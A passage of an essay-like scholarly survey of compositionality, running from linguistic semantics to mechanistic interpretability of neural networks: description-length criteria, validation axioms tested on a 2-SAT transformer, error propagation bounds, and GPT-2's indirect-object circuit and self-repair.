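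But people also understand senses that no list contains. In "John began the book", the verb needs an activity, but the noun names an object. Listeners assume that John began reading the book, or perhaps writing it, although neither verb is in the sentence. The linguist James Pustejovsky proposed adding more information to each word's dictionary entry. The entry for "book" records that people write and read books, and one of these activities completes the meaning of "began". This makes the sentence compositional again, but the dictionary now contains some general knowledge about the world, and it is hard to decide how much to include. For example, understanding "the goat began the book" requires knowing that a goat is more likely to eat a book than to read or write one.

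The philosopher François Recanati gives listeners a larger role in determining meaning. He distinguishes saturation, in which context must supply what a word such as "I" refers to, from modulation, in which listeners may adjust a word's sense to fit the situation. When a waiter says "The ham sandwich wants the bill", listeners modulate "ham sandwich" to mean the customer who ordered it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Compositionality*, Recanati thinks the content of a complex expression follows from its structure and what its parts mean on that occasion, after any modulation. He accepts that content is then not compositional in the usual sense.

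This weakens compositionality more than Kaplan's proposal does. The rule for combining meanings stays fixed, but no rule determines the meanings it combines, because listeners may use anything they know to work out what each word means. That view therefore removes the main reason for believing in compositionality, which was that knowing the dictionary and the grammar is enough to understand a new sentence.

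### Position in the sentence

A word's meaning can also depend on where it appears in a sentence. Inside quotation marks, for example, a name refers to itself instead of its bearer. Cicero and Tully were the same man, so replacing "Cicero" with "Tully" in "Cicero was a Roman" leaves the sentence true. But the same replacement in "'Cicero' has six letters" makes the sentence false.

Pagin and Westerståhl's general compositionality allows for this by giving every position a context type, such as "ordinary" or "quoted". An expression has a meaning for each type, and a function ψ determines which type the parts of a phrase receive:

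m(F(e₁, …, eₖ), t) = G(m(e₁, t′), …, m(eₖ, t′), t), where t′ = ψ(t, F).

If F adds quotation marks, ψ changes the context type from "ordinary" to "quoted". "Cicero" means the man in an ordinary context and the word itself in a quoted one.

Speakers have little extra to learn as long as there are few types. For example, one rule covers every quoted word. But if each sentence had its own type, speakers would need a separate meaning for every word in every sentence, and they might as well memorise the sentences. So the value of general compositionality depends on keeping the number of types small, which the formula doesn't require.

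### Local and global compositionality

Montague's formula is local, meaning that G takes only the meanings of a phrase's immediate parts as input. The immediate parts of "Book thieves steal" are "book thieves" and "steal". If "biblioklepts" means the same as "book thieves", then "Biblioklepts steal" must mean the same as "Book thieves steal", and any two longer sentences that differ only in which of these terms they use must also mean the same as each other. Yet "Carla believes that book thieves steal" could apparently be true while "Carla believes that biblioklepts steal" is false.

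Global compositionality lets the meaning of a sentence depend on its whole structure and on the meanings of all its parts, down to the single words. A sentence about Carla's beliefs can therefore change meaning when "biblioklepts", which is one word, replaces "book thieves", which is two words joined by a rule. But if "Cicero" and "Tully" are synonyms, swapping them still can't change what a sentence means, because both are single words.

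Pagin and Westerståhl think global compositionality is a problem for speakers, who can no longer work out the effect of a complex construction from the effects of the simpler rules that built it. A rule that joins two expressions can combine ten words in 4,862 ways without changing their order. The same function, G, applies to all of them under local compositionality, but under global compositionality each could have its own effect on meaning. Speakers would then have to learn these effects one at a time, for an infinite number of constructions.

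Real languages seem to require interpreting some phrases piece by piece and others as a unit. Verna Dankers, Elia Bruni and Dieuwke Hupkes studied this in neural machine translation in 2022. A translator can handle "kicked the ball" piece by piece, but has to treat "kicked the bucket" as a unit when it means "died".

### How to make any language compositional

All these repairs change either what counts as a meaning or what information the rule for combining meanings can use. Without limits, such changes can make any assignment of meanings compositional. Theorems by Janssen and Zadrozny show how, and a toy language with three words can illustrate them.

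Suppose a language has three words, "high", "seas" and "oceans", where "seas" and "oceans" are synonyms and "high" can go in front of either. "High oceans" means oceans at a great altitude, but "high seas" is an idiom for open water far from land. The language is not compositional, because swapping one synonym for the other changes the meaning of the phrase.

Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), replaces each meaning with a list that pairs inputs with outputs.

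| Expression | Old meaning | New meaning |
|---|---|---|
| seas | large bodies of salt water | "seas" → large bodies of salt water |
| oceans | large bodies of salt water | "oceans" → large bodies of salt water |
| high seas | open water far from land | "high seas" → open water far from land |
| high oceans | oceans at a great altitude | "high oceans" → oceans at a great altitude |
| high | at a great altitude | "high" → at a great altitude; new meaning of "seas" → new meaning of "high seas"; new meaning of "oceans" → new meaning of "high oceans" |

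A single rule now covers the whole language, which is to look up the second word's meaning in the first word's list. Looking up an expression in its own list gives its old meaning. Synonyms are no longer a problem because "seas" and "oceans" no longer have the same meaning. Zadrozny points out that one could even make the meaning of every sentence a function of the meanings of its letters.

Janssen changes the grammar instead. In the toy language, "high seas" and "high oceans" could come from two different rules, each with its own G. His result applies to any language whose expressions a computer program could list one after another. A similar result holds for neural networks.

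Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it makes the principle empty. He argues that Janssen's construction ignores the language's existing structure, and that the question of compositionality arises only for a given structure. He also shows that a much simpler trick does the same job as Zadrozny's lists. Each expression is taken to mean the pair of itself and its old meaning, so that "seas" means ("seas", large bodies of salt water). No two expressions then share a meaning, so swapping synonyms can't cause a failure. This trick reveals nothing about language, and Westerståhl thinks the same is true of the theorems.

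In the same year, Ali Kazmi and Francis Jeffry Pelletier objected that Zadrozny's lists are not the meanings anyone started with. They added that one could just as well let every expression mean itself. That is also compositional, and one can still look up the old meanings, but it is not a theory of meaning. Lappin and Zadrozny replied in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* that semanticists have replaced simple meanings with functions since Montague, and that the lists contain the old meanings, whereas an expression that means itself does not. The second point answers Kazmi and Pelletier's example, but not Westerståhl's pairs, which contain the old meanings and are plainly trivial.

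Lappin and Zadrozny have a better reply about synonyms. They argue that if swapping "seas" for "oceans" changes a phrase's meaning, no compositional theory can give the two words the same meaning, so anyone who insists that they remain synonyms is adding a requirement to compositionality. That seems right, and it means the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Both accept that the bare formula excludes almost nothing, but they differ over whether the principle always included further requirements.

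Kazmi and Pelletier also held that the existence of a compositional analysis is no reason to adopt it. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, illustrate this with "pull strings", meaning to use one's influence. A linguist who treats the idiom as non-compositional is making a claim about how idioms work, which an artificial compositional analysis doesn't refute. People also say "pull legal strings", which is better evidence against the claim because "legal" seems to modify a meaningful part of the idiom.

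### Constraints that restore the content

The most obvious remedy is to choose the grammar using evidence that doesn't depend on meaning. Linguists can test whether a string of words forms a unit by moving it to the front of the sentence. For example, "The boy believed the book fell" can become "The book fell, the boy believed". But "the book fell" can't be moved to the front of "The boy who put the note in the book fell", so it is probably not a unit there. Rules that have to fit this kind of evidence can't simply be invented to suit the meanings, as they are in Janssen's method.

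A theory also has to respect people's judgements about whole sentences, as well as about words. Westerståhl discusses a pair of examples from Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof:

- A man is walking in the park. He whistles.
- It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park. He whistles.

The opening sentences are true in the same situations, but only the first gives "he" someone to refer to. If a sentence's meaning is only the conditions under which it is true, compositionality fails here. Groenendijk and Stokhof restored it by including in a sentence's meaning what later pronouns can refer to.

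This change to the meanings also explains other cases. A speaker who dropped ten marbles can say "I found all but one of them. It is probably under the sofa." It would be odd to say "I found nine of them. It is probably under the sofa", although one marble is missing in both versions. Only the first version mentions the missing marble in a way that lets "it" refer to that marble. Zadrozny also restored compositionality by changing the meanings, but his entry for "high seas" explains only that phrase.

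Zadrozny's own remedy is to restrict G to some class of simple functions, and he calls a semantics that meets such a restriction systematic. He uses numerals as an example. If a grammar builds numerals by adding digits on the right, 472 consists of 47 and 2, and the value of the whole is always ten times the value of the first part plus the value of the second. If the grammar adds digits on the left, 472 consists of 4 and 72, and the 4 stands for 400 in front of 72 but 40 in front of 7. Zadrozny proves that in this case no polynomial in the values of the two parts gives the right answer for every numeral.

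More complicated functions wouldn't help either, because "7" and "07" have the same value, but putting a 4 in front turns them into 47 and 407. The left-hand grammar works if the meaning of a numeral includes its length as well as its value. Adding length is reasonable because it takes only one extra number per numeral, and a simple rule for updating that number covers every case. A list with a separate line for each numeral would also satisfy Montague's formula, but it would leave out the pattern.

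Restricting the rules within one language may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Crypto-English, a language invented by Szabó that matches English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" have exchanged meanings. If English satisfies the formula, so does Crypto-English, even though the meanings of "elephants", "are" and "grey" surely don't combine into a claim about Caesar. To exclude Crypto-English, a theory has to require that the same structure and word meanings produce the same sentence meaning in every human language.

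### Interpretation at the speed of speech

Theories of language must also fit what speakers can do. Peter Pagin observes that the usual arguments for compositionality, such as people's ability to understand new sentences, show only that people can compute meanings, which doesn't have to be done compositionally. In the toy language, a rule could assign the meaning "open water far from land" to any phrase whose second word is spelled "seas". Every word would keep its old meaning, and a speaker could still work out what every phrase means.

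Pagin prefers compositional rules because they make interpretation faster. *Compositionality, Computability, and Complexity* (2020) examines semantic theories whose rules can depend on the expressions themselves as well as their meanings. If the grammar lets expressions combine freely, the work of interpretation can grow factorially, as 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n, which is about 3.6 million for n = 10 and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for n = 20. Joining ten words two at a time under a compositional theory takes only nine rule applications. In a report on the research project behind this work, Pagin describes compositionality as necessary for tractable interpretation.

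This condition is not sufficient, because a single application of G could take too long. Pagin has therefore also studied stronger principles that build the rules of combination from a few elementary operations. Compositional languages are also preferable because they require less memory. As Pagin (2011) points out in *Compositionality, Complexity, and Evolution*, speakers need to store much less than if they learned each sentence separately.

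The argument from speed works against non-compositional rules that apply throughout a language with an unrestricted grammar, but it is much weaker against isolated exceptions. The linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that English has about 25,000 idioms, and a speaker who had memorised them could recall one quickly. Using context can also be fast. In chess notation, "Nb5" means that a knight moved to the square b5, but it often doesn't specify which knight. Readers who have followed the game know at once, even if they have never seen that game before. Limited resources therefore favour a language that is mostly compositional, with exceptions that speakers can store and context they can easily track.

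### Parts that turn up more than once

The philosopher Ryan Nefdt proposes a more basic requirement, the Meaningful Parts Principle: compositionality requires meaningful parts to compose. McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*, build on this and require that people be able to identify each part in more than one context, so it must also occur by itself or in another combination. "Kith", for example, survives in modern English almost only in "kith and kin", so it is hard to say what it contributes to the phrase.

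McCurdy and colleagues apply the requirement to neural networks. They call a model's behaviour compositional if, whenever it handles the parts of an input correctly alone or in other combinations, it also handles the whole input correctly. They say a useful definition must exclude a trivial sense in which every network is compositional. If one cuts a list of activations in half, the direct effects of the two halves on the next layer add up to the effect of the whole list. This is true of any cut, so it gives no reason to think either half means anything.

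Their definition concerns only behaviour and deliberately leaves open whether the parts people recognise correspond to anything in the model's internal computation. Nefdt distinguishes three cases. In process compositionality, the system computes the whole from the parts. In state compositionality, a theorist can analyse the structure that way but makes no claim about what the system does. In outcome compositionality, only the inputs and outputs fit the pattern. "Better late than never" has a compositional analysis, but most speakers have probably memorised it. Nefdt and Potts think that large language models learn to process language compositionally in at least some cases, and that this may explain how the models cope with new expressions.

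## The case that approximate compositionality is enough

Semanticists loosened compositionality by changing what counts as a meaning or what the rules of combination can use. Supporters of approximate compositionality loosen it by allowing some error. They ask only that the parts of an explanation reproduce what a network does to within a stated error, on a stated range of inputs, and well enough for a stated purpose. Physicists accept explanations of this kind. The theory of ideal gases ignores the forces between molecules, so it isn't exactly true of any real gas, but it describes low-density gases well.

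### Near-decomposability

The gas example comes from the economist Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are strong and those between parts are weak but not negligible. His main illustration is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly.

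Suppose one room has two cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees, and another has two at 0 and 20. After a few hours, the cubicles in the first room will both be close to 20 degrees and those in the second close to 10. After several days, the whole building will be close to 15. Each room behaves almost as if the other weren't there for the first few hours, and over the following days it responds only to the other's average temperature. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to predict the changes over days.

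Simon made "weak" precise by setting a limit, ε, on the rate of heat flow between any two rooms. The smaller ε is, the fewer systems qualify. The choice of ε can also determine what the parts are. Covalent bonds have energies of roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while hydrogen bonds have about 10. A cut-off just below the covalent bond energies divides a substance into molecules, but a cut-off below the hydrogen bond energies would treat molecules joined by hydrogen bonds as a single part.

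To show how much work independent parts save, Simon described a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicked at its correct setting, they would need about 500.

Simon also argued that complex systems evolve much faster from stable sub-assemblies, so most complex systems in nature should be nearly decomposable. This argument applies less well to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together instead of joining finished pieces. Simon acknowledged that complex systems without this structure may exist but largely escape people's observation and understanding. Interpretability researchers could have the same blind spot if they mostly publish the circuits they understand.

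Weak connections can also matter more than their size suggests. A commentary with the same title, *The architecture of complexity*, points out that real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon only hoped these were less important. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that in non-linear systems, small initial differences can grow large over time. Heat flow evens out differences between rooms, but a later layer of a network might amplify a weak signal from an earlier one.

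### Wiring and boxes

Near-decomposability describes how strongly parts interact, but explaining a network also requires describing what the parts do. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, treat a model as a diagram of boxes connected by wires, plus a function for each box. They formalize this with category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. In a simple example, a model predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, both affect how wet the ground is, and wetness affects slipperiness. The diagram shows which quantities depend on which, and the functions specify how.

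A person can label a wire "rain" based on its place in the diagram or on how its values behave. Tull and colleagues require the two labels to agree wherever both exist. If the "rain" wire had its highest values in the driest season, the label would be wrong. An interpretation can leave some wires and boxes unlabeled.

Gauderis and colleagues adopt this requirement for mechanistic interpretability. Labels based only on structure may not match what the components do, while those based only on behaviour may explain two components in the same way even though they work differently. If both kinds of label have to agree, the explanation must fit both the mechanism and its effects.

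Exact agreement is too strict a standard for most trained networks. In the framework of Tull and colleagues, an input has no influence on an output if one can compute the output without it. They note that deep networks typically meet this condition only approximately, because their layers are so densely connected. A diagram that leaves out any wires will therefore be slightly wrong about most networks. Gauderis and colleagues allow for this by applying a tolerance to both the descriptions of components and changes in the wiring.

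*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts a model as interpretable only if it satisfies every one of a set of symmetries, each of which requires something to stay the same under certain changes. Gauderis and colleagues object that a network not designed to meet these conditions is not guaranteed to meet them. They prefer to treat interpretability as a matter of degree.

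### Animals and colours

An error tolerance alone doesn't identify a good explanation, since a complete list of the weights has no error. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also want explanations to be short. They start from the principle of minimum description length, which favours the explanation that needs the fewest bits, counting both the explanation and the corrections to its mistakes.

Suppose a network receives one of 8 animals and one of 8 colours and outputs a six-bit code. A table of the outputs for all 64 pairs takes 64 × 6 = 384 bits. But if the first three bits of the output depend only on the animal and the last three only on the colour, two tables of eight three-bit entries are enough. Together they take 48 bits, and describing how to combine them might take another 10, for a total of 58.

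Now suppose some pairs don't follow the rule. Correcting each one takes 12 bits, 6 to identify the pair and 6 to give the right output.

| Exceptions | Two small tables with corrections | One large table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 bits | 384 bits |
| 5 | 118 bits | 384 bits |
| 27 | 382 bits | 384 bits |
| 28 | 394 bits | 384 bits |

Decomposition still saves bits with 27 exceptions, even though the two small tables then give the wrong output for 42% of the pairs. Saving bits is therefore a weak test of whether a network is compositional. The number of exceptions allowed also depends on the code. If a string of 64 zeros and ones marks which pairs are exceptions, and each exception's correct output takes another 6 bits, decomposition saves bits with up to 43 exceptions, or two thirds of the table.

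If errors on 5% of the pairs are acceptable, an explanation can leave out the corrections for three exceptions and shrink from 94 bits to 58. Gauderis and colleagues similarly set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it, instead of adding length and error together. They can do this because a network's weights, unlike noisy data, are known exactly.

*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) uses a similar idea to define compositionality. A representation is more compositional the more it can be compressed by describing it as a function of parts. By that standard, the network with 5 exceptions is more compositional than the one with 27. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) also bases its definition on Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers must make assumptions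 to estimate it. The 2024 paper assumes that the shortest program that produces a representation first lists the parts and then converts them into the full representation.

### The parsimony criterion

The bits in the example measure only what Gauderis and colleagues call representation complexity, the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the functions in the boxes. They add interpretation complexity, the number of bits needed to relate those functions to ideas that a person understands. They prove that the shortest statement of the explanation is at most as long as the sum of the two. This is because the wiring and the boxes are enough to reconstruct the network's function, and applying the method of interpretation to that function yields the explanation.

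Their parsimony criterion compares two decompositions of the same network. A decomposition with a simpler representation gives a description at least as short overall if and only if

decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity.

With five exceptions, the two small tables save 266 bits, so they are the better choice unless interpreting them takes more than 266 extra bits.

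The criterion follows from the definitions by rearranging an inequality. It compares upper bounds, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the shortest possible explanation gets shorter. It is also hard to apply, because interpretation complexity depends on the reader and researchers have studied it much less than representation complexity.

Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to decompositions they expect people to find easier, such as sparse ones. If a shorter representation in that code never comes with a harder interpretation, every compression passes the criterion. The result is valid, but that condition assumes most of what one would want to know. The hope that compression will produce understandable explanations depends on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand what successful networks learn, although the theorems don't.

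They also give their own example, a network made only of linear steps that scores two animals and two colours from 64 input features. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire. Describing the network as a single box takes 2,096 bits. A version in which the animal and colour scores share a hidden step takes 1,824 bits. Removing the connection from the hidden step to the colour scores reduces this to 1,744 without changing the output.

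Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so merging the two that produce the animal scores would reduce the total further, to 1,136 bits by the same counting method. But that would delete an intermediate step that the network carries out. If the tolerance applies only to the final output, the shortest explanation can leave out part of the mechanism.

Existing methods apply the tolerance in different places. Transcoders have to match each component they replace, so they can miss regularities that span several components. Attribution graphs, like the one for the capital of Texas, only have to match the model as a whole, so they can capture those regularities, but their parts don't have to correspond to particular parts of the model.

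### Four tests on a small transformer

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, offer a way to measure how well an explanation matches a network at each stage. They write the explanation as a program whose steps line up with stages of the network. One function translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. They then state four axioms, each of which limits how often a comparison may fail on inputs from a given source:

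- **Component equivalence:** given the network's actual state before a step, the program predicts its state afterwards.
- **Prefix equivalence:** starting from the original input and using only its own results, the program matches the network's state after every step.
- **Component replaceability:** the network gives the same answer when the program carries out one of its steps.
- **Prefix replaceability:** the network gives the same answer when the program carries out all the steps up to some point.

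They tested these axioms on a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models. They had trained it on a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is a formula such as "(x or y) and (y or not z)", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. The network got 99.76% of the test formulas right.

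Their explanation has three steps. The first layer splits the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 hidden neurons then check whether particular assignments of true and false to the five variables satisfy the formula. There are only 32 possible assignments. Finally, the network outputs "yes" if any of these neurons is active enough.

Palumbo and colleagues described the 34 neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists a few assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron will activate if any of them satisfies the formula. The more detailed one uses small decision trees, which can also include assignments that turn the neuron off. The table shows how often each version of the program, starting from the original input, failed to match the network. Each figure is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

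| State compared | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Activity of the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The decision trees describe the inside of the network better, but the simple lists are better at predicting its answers, so the choice between them depends on what the explanation is for. The error rates for the neurons look high partly because a single wrong prediction among the 34 counts as a failure. If the errors were independent, a failure rate of 18.2% would correspond to an error rate of about 0.6% per neuron.

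Replacing parts of the network with the program also worked fairly well. When the program split the formula into clauses and the network did the rest, the answer changed in at most 4.2% of cases. When the program also used the decision trees to predict the neurons' activity, the figure was 1.3%.

The last result depends on a choice in the translation. A neuron counts as active if its activation is above 0.5, but the researchers set active neurons to 2 when translating the program's predictions back into activations. Without this boost, the answer changed in about 25% of cases. The boost makes up for a simplification in the program, which needs only one active neuron for a "yes", whereas the real network may have to add up several moderately active ones.

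### How errors grow

An explanation can pass every component test and still fail as a whole, because the tests give each step the network's true state and so don't measure how errors carry over from one step to the next. Palumbo and colleagues prove that if each step fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the first i steps together fail on at most iε, since the whole can go wrong only on inputs where some step does. If each step has an error rate of 1%, ten steps together fail on at most 10% of inputs, but for a hundred steps the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

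To see this happen, they replaced 1% of the clauses in the program's first step with random ones. Each formula has ten clauses, so this should introduce an error into about 9.6% of the formulas (1 − 0.99¹⁰), which is close to what they measured.

| Test, using decision trees | Original program | Program with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, tested alone | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Neurons, after the previous step | 18.2% | 21.2% |
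| Final answer, tested alone | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| Final answer, after all previous steps | 1.28% | 3.15% |

Testing the later steps alone didn't detect the new errors. But the error rate also fell, from 21.2% at the neurons to 3.15% in the final answer. The last step depends only on whether any neuron is active enough, so many mistakes about which ones are don't change the answer. The worst-case limit would have made this explanation look much less reliable than it was.

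Similar reasoning applies to errors that are distances instead of failure rates. Suppose the description of each step is off by at most ε, and each step can stretch any error it receives by a factor of at most K. After n steps, the total error is at most

ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

With ten steps and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.02 if K is one half, 0.1 if K is 1, and 10.23 if K is 2. Gauderis and colleagues write that reconstructing each component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. That is true if the components are exactly right, but if each is only within a tolerance, one also needs to know how much the network amplifies errors, which their framework leaves out.

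*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports a similar problem in practice. The paper proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, using an understanding of their mechanism. Better understanding allowed shorter proofs. Less faithful interpretations led to weaker guarantees, so the strength of a guarantee can measure how faithful an interpretation is.

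The main obstacle was an accumulation of small errors with no apparent structure. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction. A hundred errors of 0.01 could add up to 1, though with random signs they would typically add up to about 0.1. The paper suggests that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. Those estimates would usually be more accurate, but they wouldn't rule out the worst case.

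### Who sets the tolerance

Gauderis and colleagues leave the tolerance, the distance measure and the inputs to the user, so researchers could adjust them until their explanation passes.

Palumbo and colleagues' tests show how much such choices can matter. Their program almost always identified the clauses when "x or y" counted as the same clause as "y or x", but it failed on about 85% of formulas when the order had to match. Ignoring the order is reasonable here, because the two clauses mean the same thing and the second layer treats them almost identically.

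Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing explanation of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, but the result is harder to judge. According to that explanation, the network turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles. The explanation failed completely when they rounded the intermediate values to one decimal place before comparing them. It passed with no mismatches when they instead treated two intermediate states as equal if both led to the same later results. The second comparison suits someone who wants to know whether the differences affect the answer. But it makes the test of intermediate states partly a test of final answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it weakens the check on the network's internal behaviour.

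Researchers could prevent most abuse by fixing the tolerance before running the tests or reporting results for several tolerances. Similarly, people may disagree about the value of Simon's ε, but once someone states it, anyone can check whether a system qualifies.

Even a perfectly accurate explanation of a model can be useless for some purposes. Tull and colleagues imagine a model that correctly gives a person a 15% chance of having a stroke within five years, based on age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. An explanation might show how much each factor affected the prediction. But the person couldn't safely use it to decide what to change, because changing one factor in real life can change others, and the model may rely on correlations that aren't causes.

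### Rare exceptions

Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection that compression removes dangerous edge cases applies here too. Suppose one of the 64 animal–colour pairs triggers a harmful output. An explanation that ignores this pair is still correct for 98% of the inputs. Correcting the explanation takes 12 bits whether the exception is harmful or harmless, so description length gives no reason to favour one correction over the other.

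Random testing easily misses such cases. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches in the clauses of 80,000 test formulas, but this shows with 95% confidence only that mismatches are rarer than about 1 in 27,000. Showing that they are rarer than 1 in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Even that result would apply only to formulas generated in the same way. People who attack language models would look for the exceptions rather than choose prompts at random.

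Supporters of approximate compositionality can reply that the tolerance can vary across inputs. Gauderis and colleagues let users measure errors on the inputs they care about most, and include cases in which a researcher has altered the network's activations. A safety team could require near-perfect accuracy on prompts about weapons and accept larger errors on prompts about poetry. This helps with dangers the team has anticipated, but not with a trigger that looks like an ordinary line of poetry. To guard against such triggers, the team would need a limit on the worst error over all inputs, which is much harder to prove than a limit on the average error.

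Leftover errors can also contain patterns. Suppose all the exceptions involve one animal, the chameleon, for which the network outputs the same code whatever the colour. Correcting the eight pairs separately takes 96 bits, but a rule takes about 9 bits (3 to name the animal and 6 to give the code). Someone who allowed errors on one pair in eight could miss this rule. Researchers who allow errors should therefore publish them with the explanation, so that others can search them for rules.

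An explanation that is right 98% of the time can therefore show what a network usually does with animals and colours, but not that the network never does anything harmful.

### Readers with unlimited time

Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of complexity assumes a reader with unlimited computing capacity. Suppose the 384 bits in the large table were consecutive binary digits of π, starting at the billionth. A short program could generate them, so the table would have a very short description. A reader with unlimited time could recover every entry from that description, but nobody could use it to work out by hand what the network does with a blue horse. A child could use the two small tables, even though they take more bits than a brief instruction such as "start at the billionth digit of π" would on its own.

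Epiplexity, the proposed replacement, would rule out descriptions that take too long to unpack, but people also have limited memory and attention and find some ideas more familiar than others. Researchers could measure these limits more directly by giving people an explanation and testing how quickly and accurately they predict the network's outputs on new inputs.

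## Whether parts keep their role when the context changes

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a word must make "approximately the same semantic contribution to each expression in which it occurs". They applied the same requirement to the mental representations behind language. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that later tests of neural networks mostly check behaviour rather than representations, although a network can often get the right answers without meeting this requirement. Researchers have to intervene on a network's parts in different contexts to find out whether they meet it.

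In one sense, a network's parts always keep their role, because the weights stay the same from prompt to prompt and so each attention head and neuron always applies the same formula to its inputs. The open question is whether a short description of what a part does also holds in every context. The part could follow a short rule that takes context as an input, like Kaplan's rule for the word "I" or the rules of the hidden units in the exclusive-or network, or it could need a new description for each kind of prompt.

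### The indirect-object circuit

Perhaps the best-known circuit in a language model works out who receives something. If a sentence says that Mary and John went to the store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the circuit supplies "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found it in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They used path patching, which changes only the signal that one head sends to chosen later parts. Their circuit has 26 heads, and most of them contribute to three steps:

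1. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and induction heads do the same by another route.
2. S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for the subject, John) turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

With the other attention heads fixed at their average outputs, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured by the difference in their log probabilities. Wang and colleagues also used the weights of the Name Mover Heads to calculate what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the Name Mover Heads consistently copy whatever name they attend to.

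Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences by raising the score for B after "A B … A". In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate where "John" first appeared. The earlier description still fits what the induction heads attend to in the new task, but not the effect they have.

The three steps should fail if the prompt mentions Mary twice as well, because removing every repeated name then leaves none. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by first adding "Mary was happy" to the prompt, then adding "Mary sat on a bench" as well. The table gives the preference for "Mary" on the same logarithmic scale, where 2.12 means odds of about 8 to 1.

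| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found on this kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary mentioned once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the whole model only because researchers test a circuit by switching off every connection outside it. These included the connections that would have let the heads detect that "Mary" was repeated. Without them, the heads could detect only the repetition of "John", which happened to give the right answer.

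Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections. They had to add 10 connections for the second mention of Mary and another 10 for the third. So the heads kept their functions, and the mistake was in the three-step summary. The model reduces its attention to repeated names by varying amounts, partly depending on which name came first, rather than removing them. One early head attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary". This rule takes context as an input, although Nainani and colleagues have not fully worked it out.

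Later work found more variation in what the heads receive. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For every head that attended to a word, they looked for contributions from earlier parts of the model that, if removed, would stop the head from attending to that word. The circuits formed clear clusters, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on minor differences in wording in Pythia-160M, another small model. The same heads received different signals in different clusters. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the model reused the heads, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

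*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. A Name Mover Head can therefore keep its role of copying a name even when the information that determines which name it copies comes in several forms. A short description of its output holds across prompts, but a full description of its input has to list those forms.

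### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three Name Mover Heads, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. Of the eight heads that then affected the answer most, four had already behaved much like Name Mover Heads, but one had mostly copied the wrong name.

When part of a network is ablated, later parts sometimes compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this by comparing an attention head's direct effect, the amount by which its own output raises the score of the correct next word, with how much that score falls when the head is ablated. If the direct effect is 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3. The paper found self-repair in several families of models and on ordinary text, though it was usually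 incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes later parts overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

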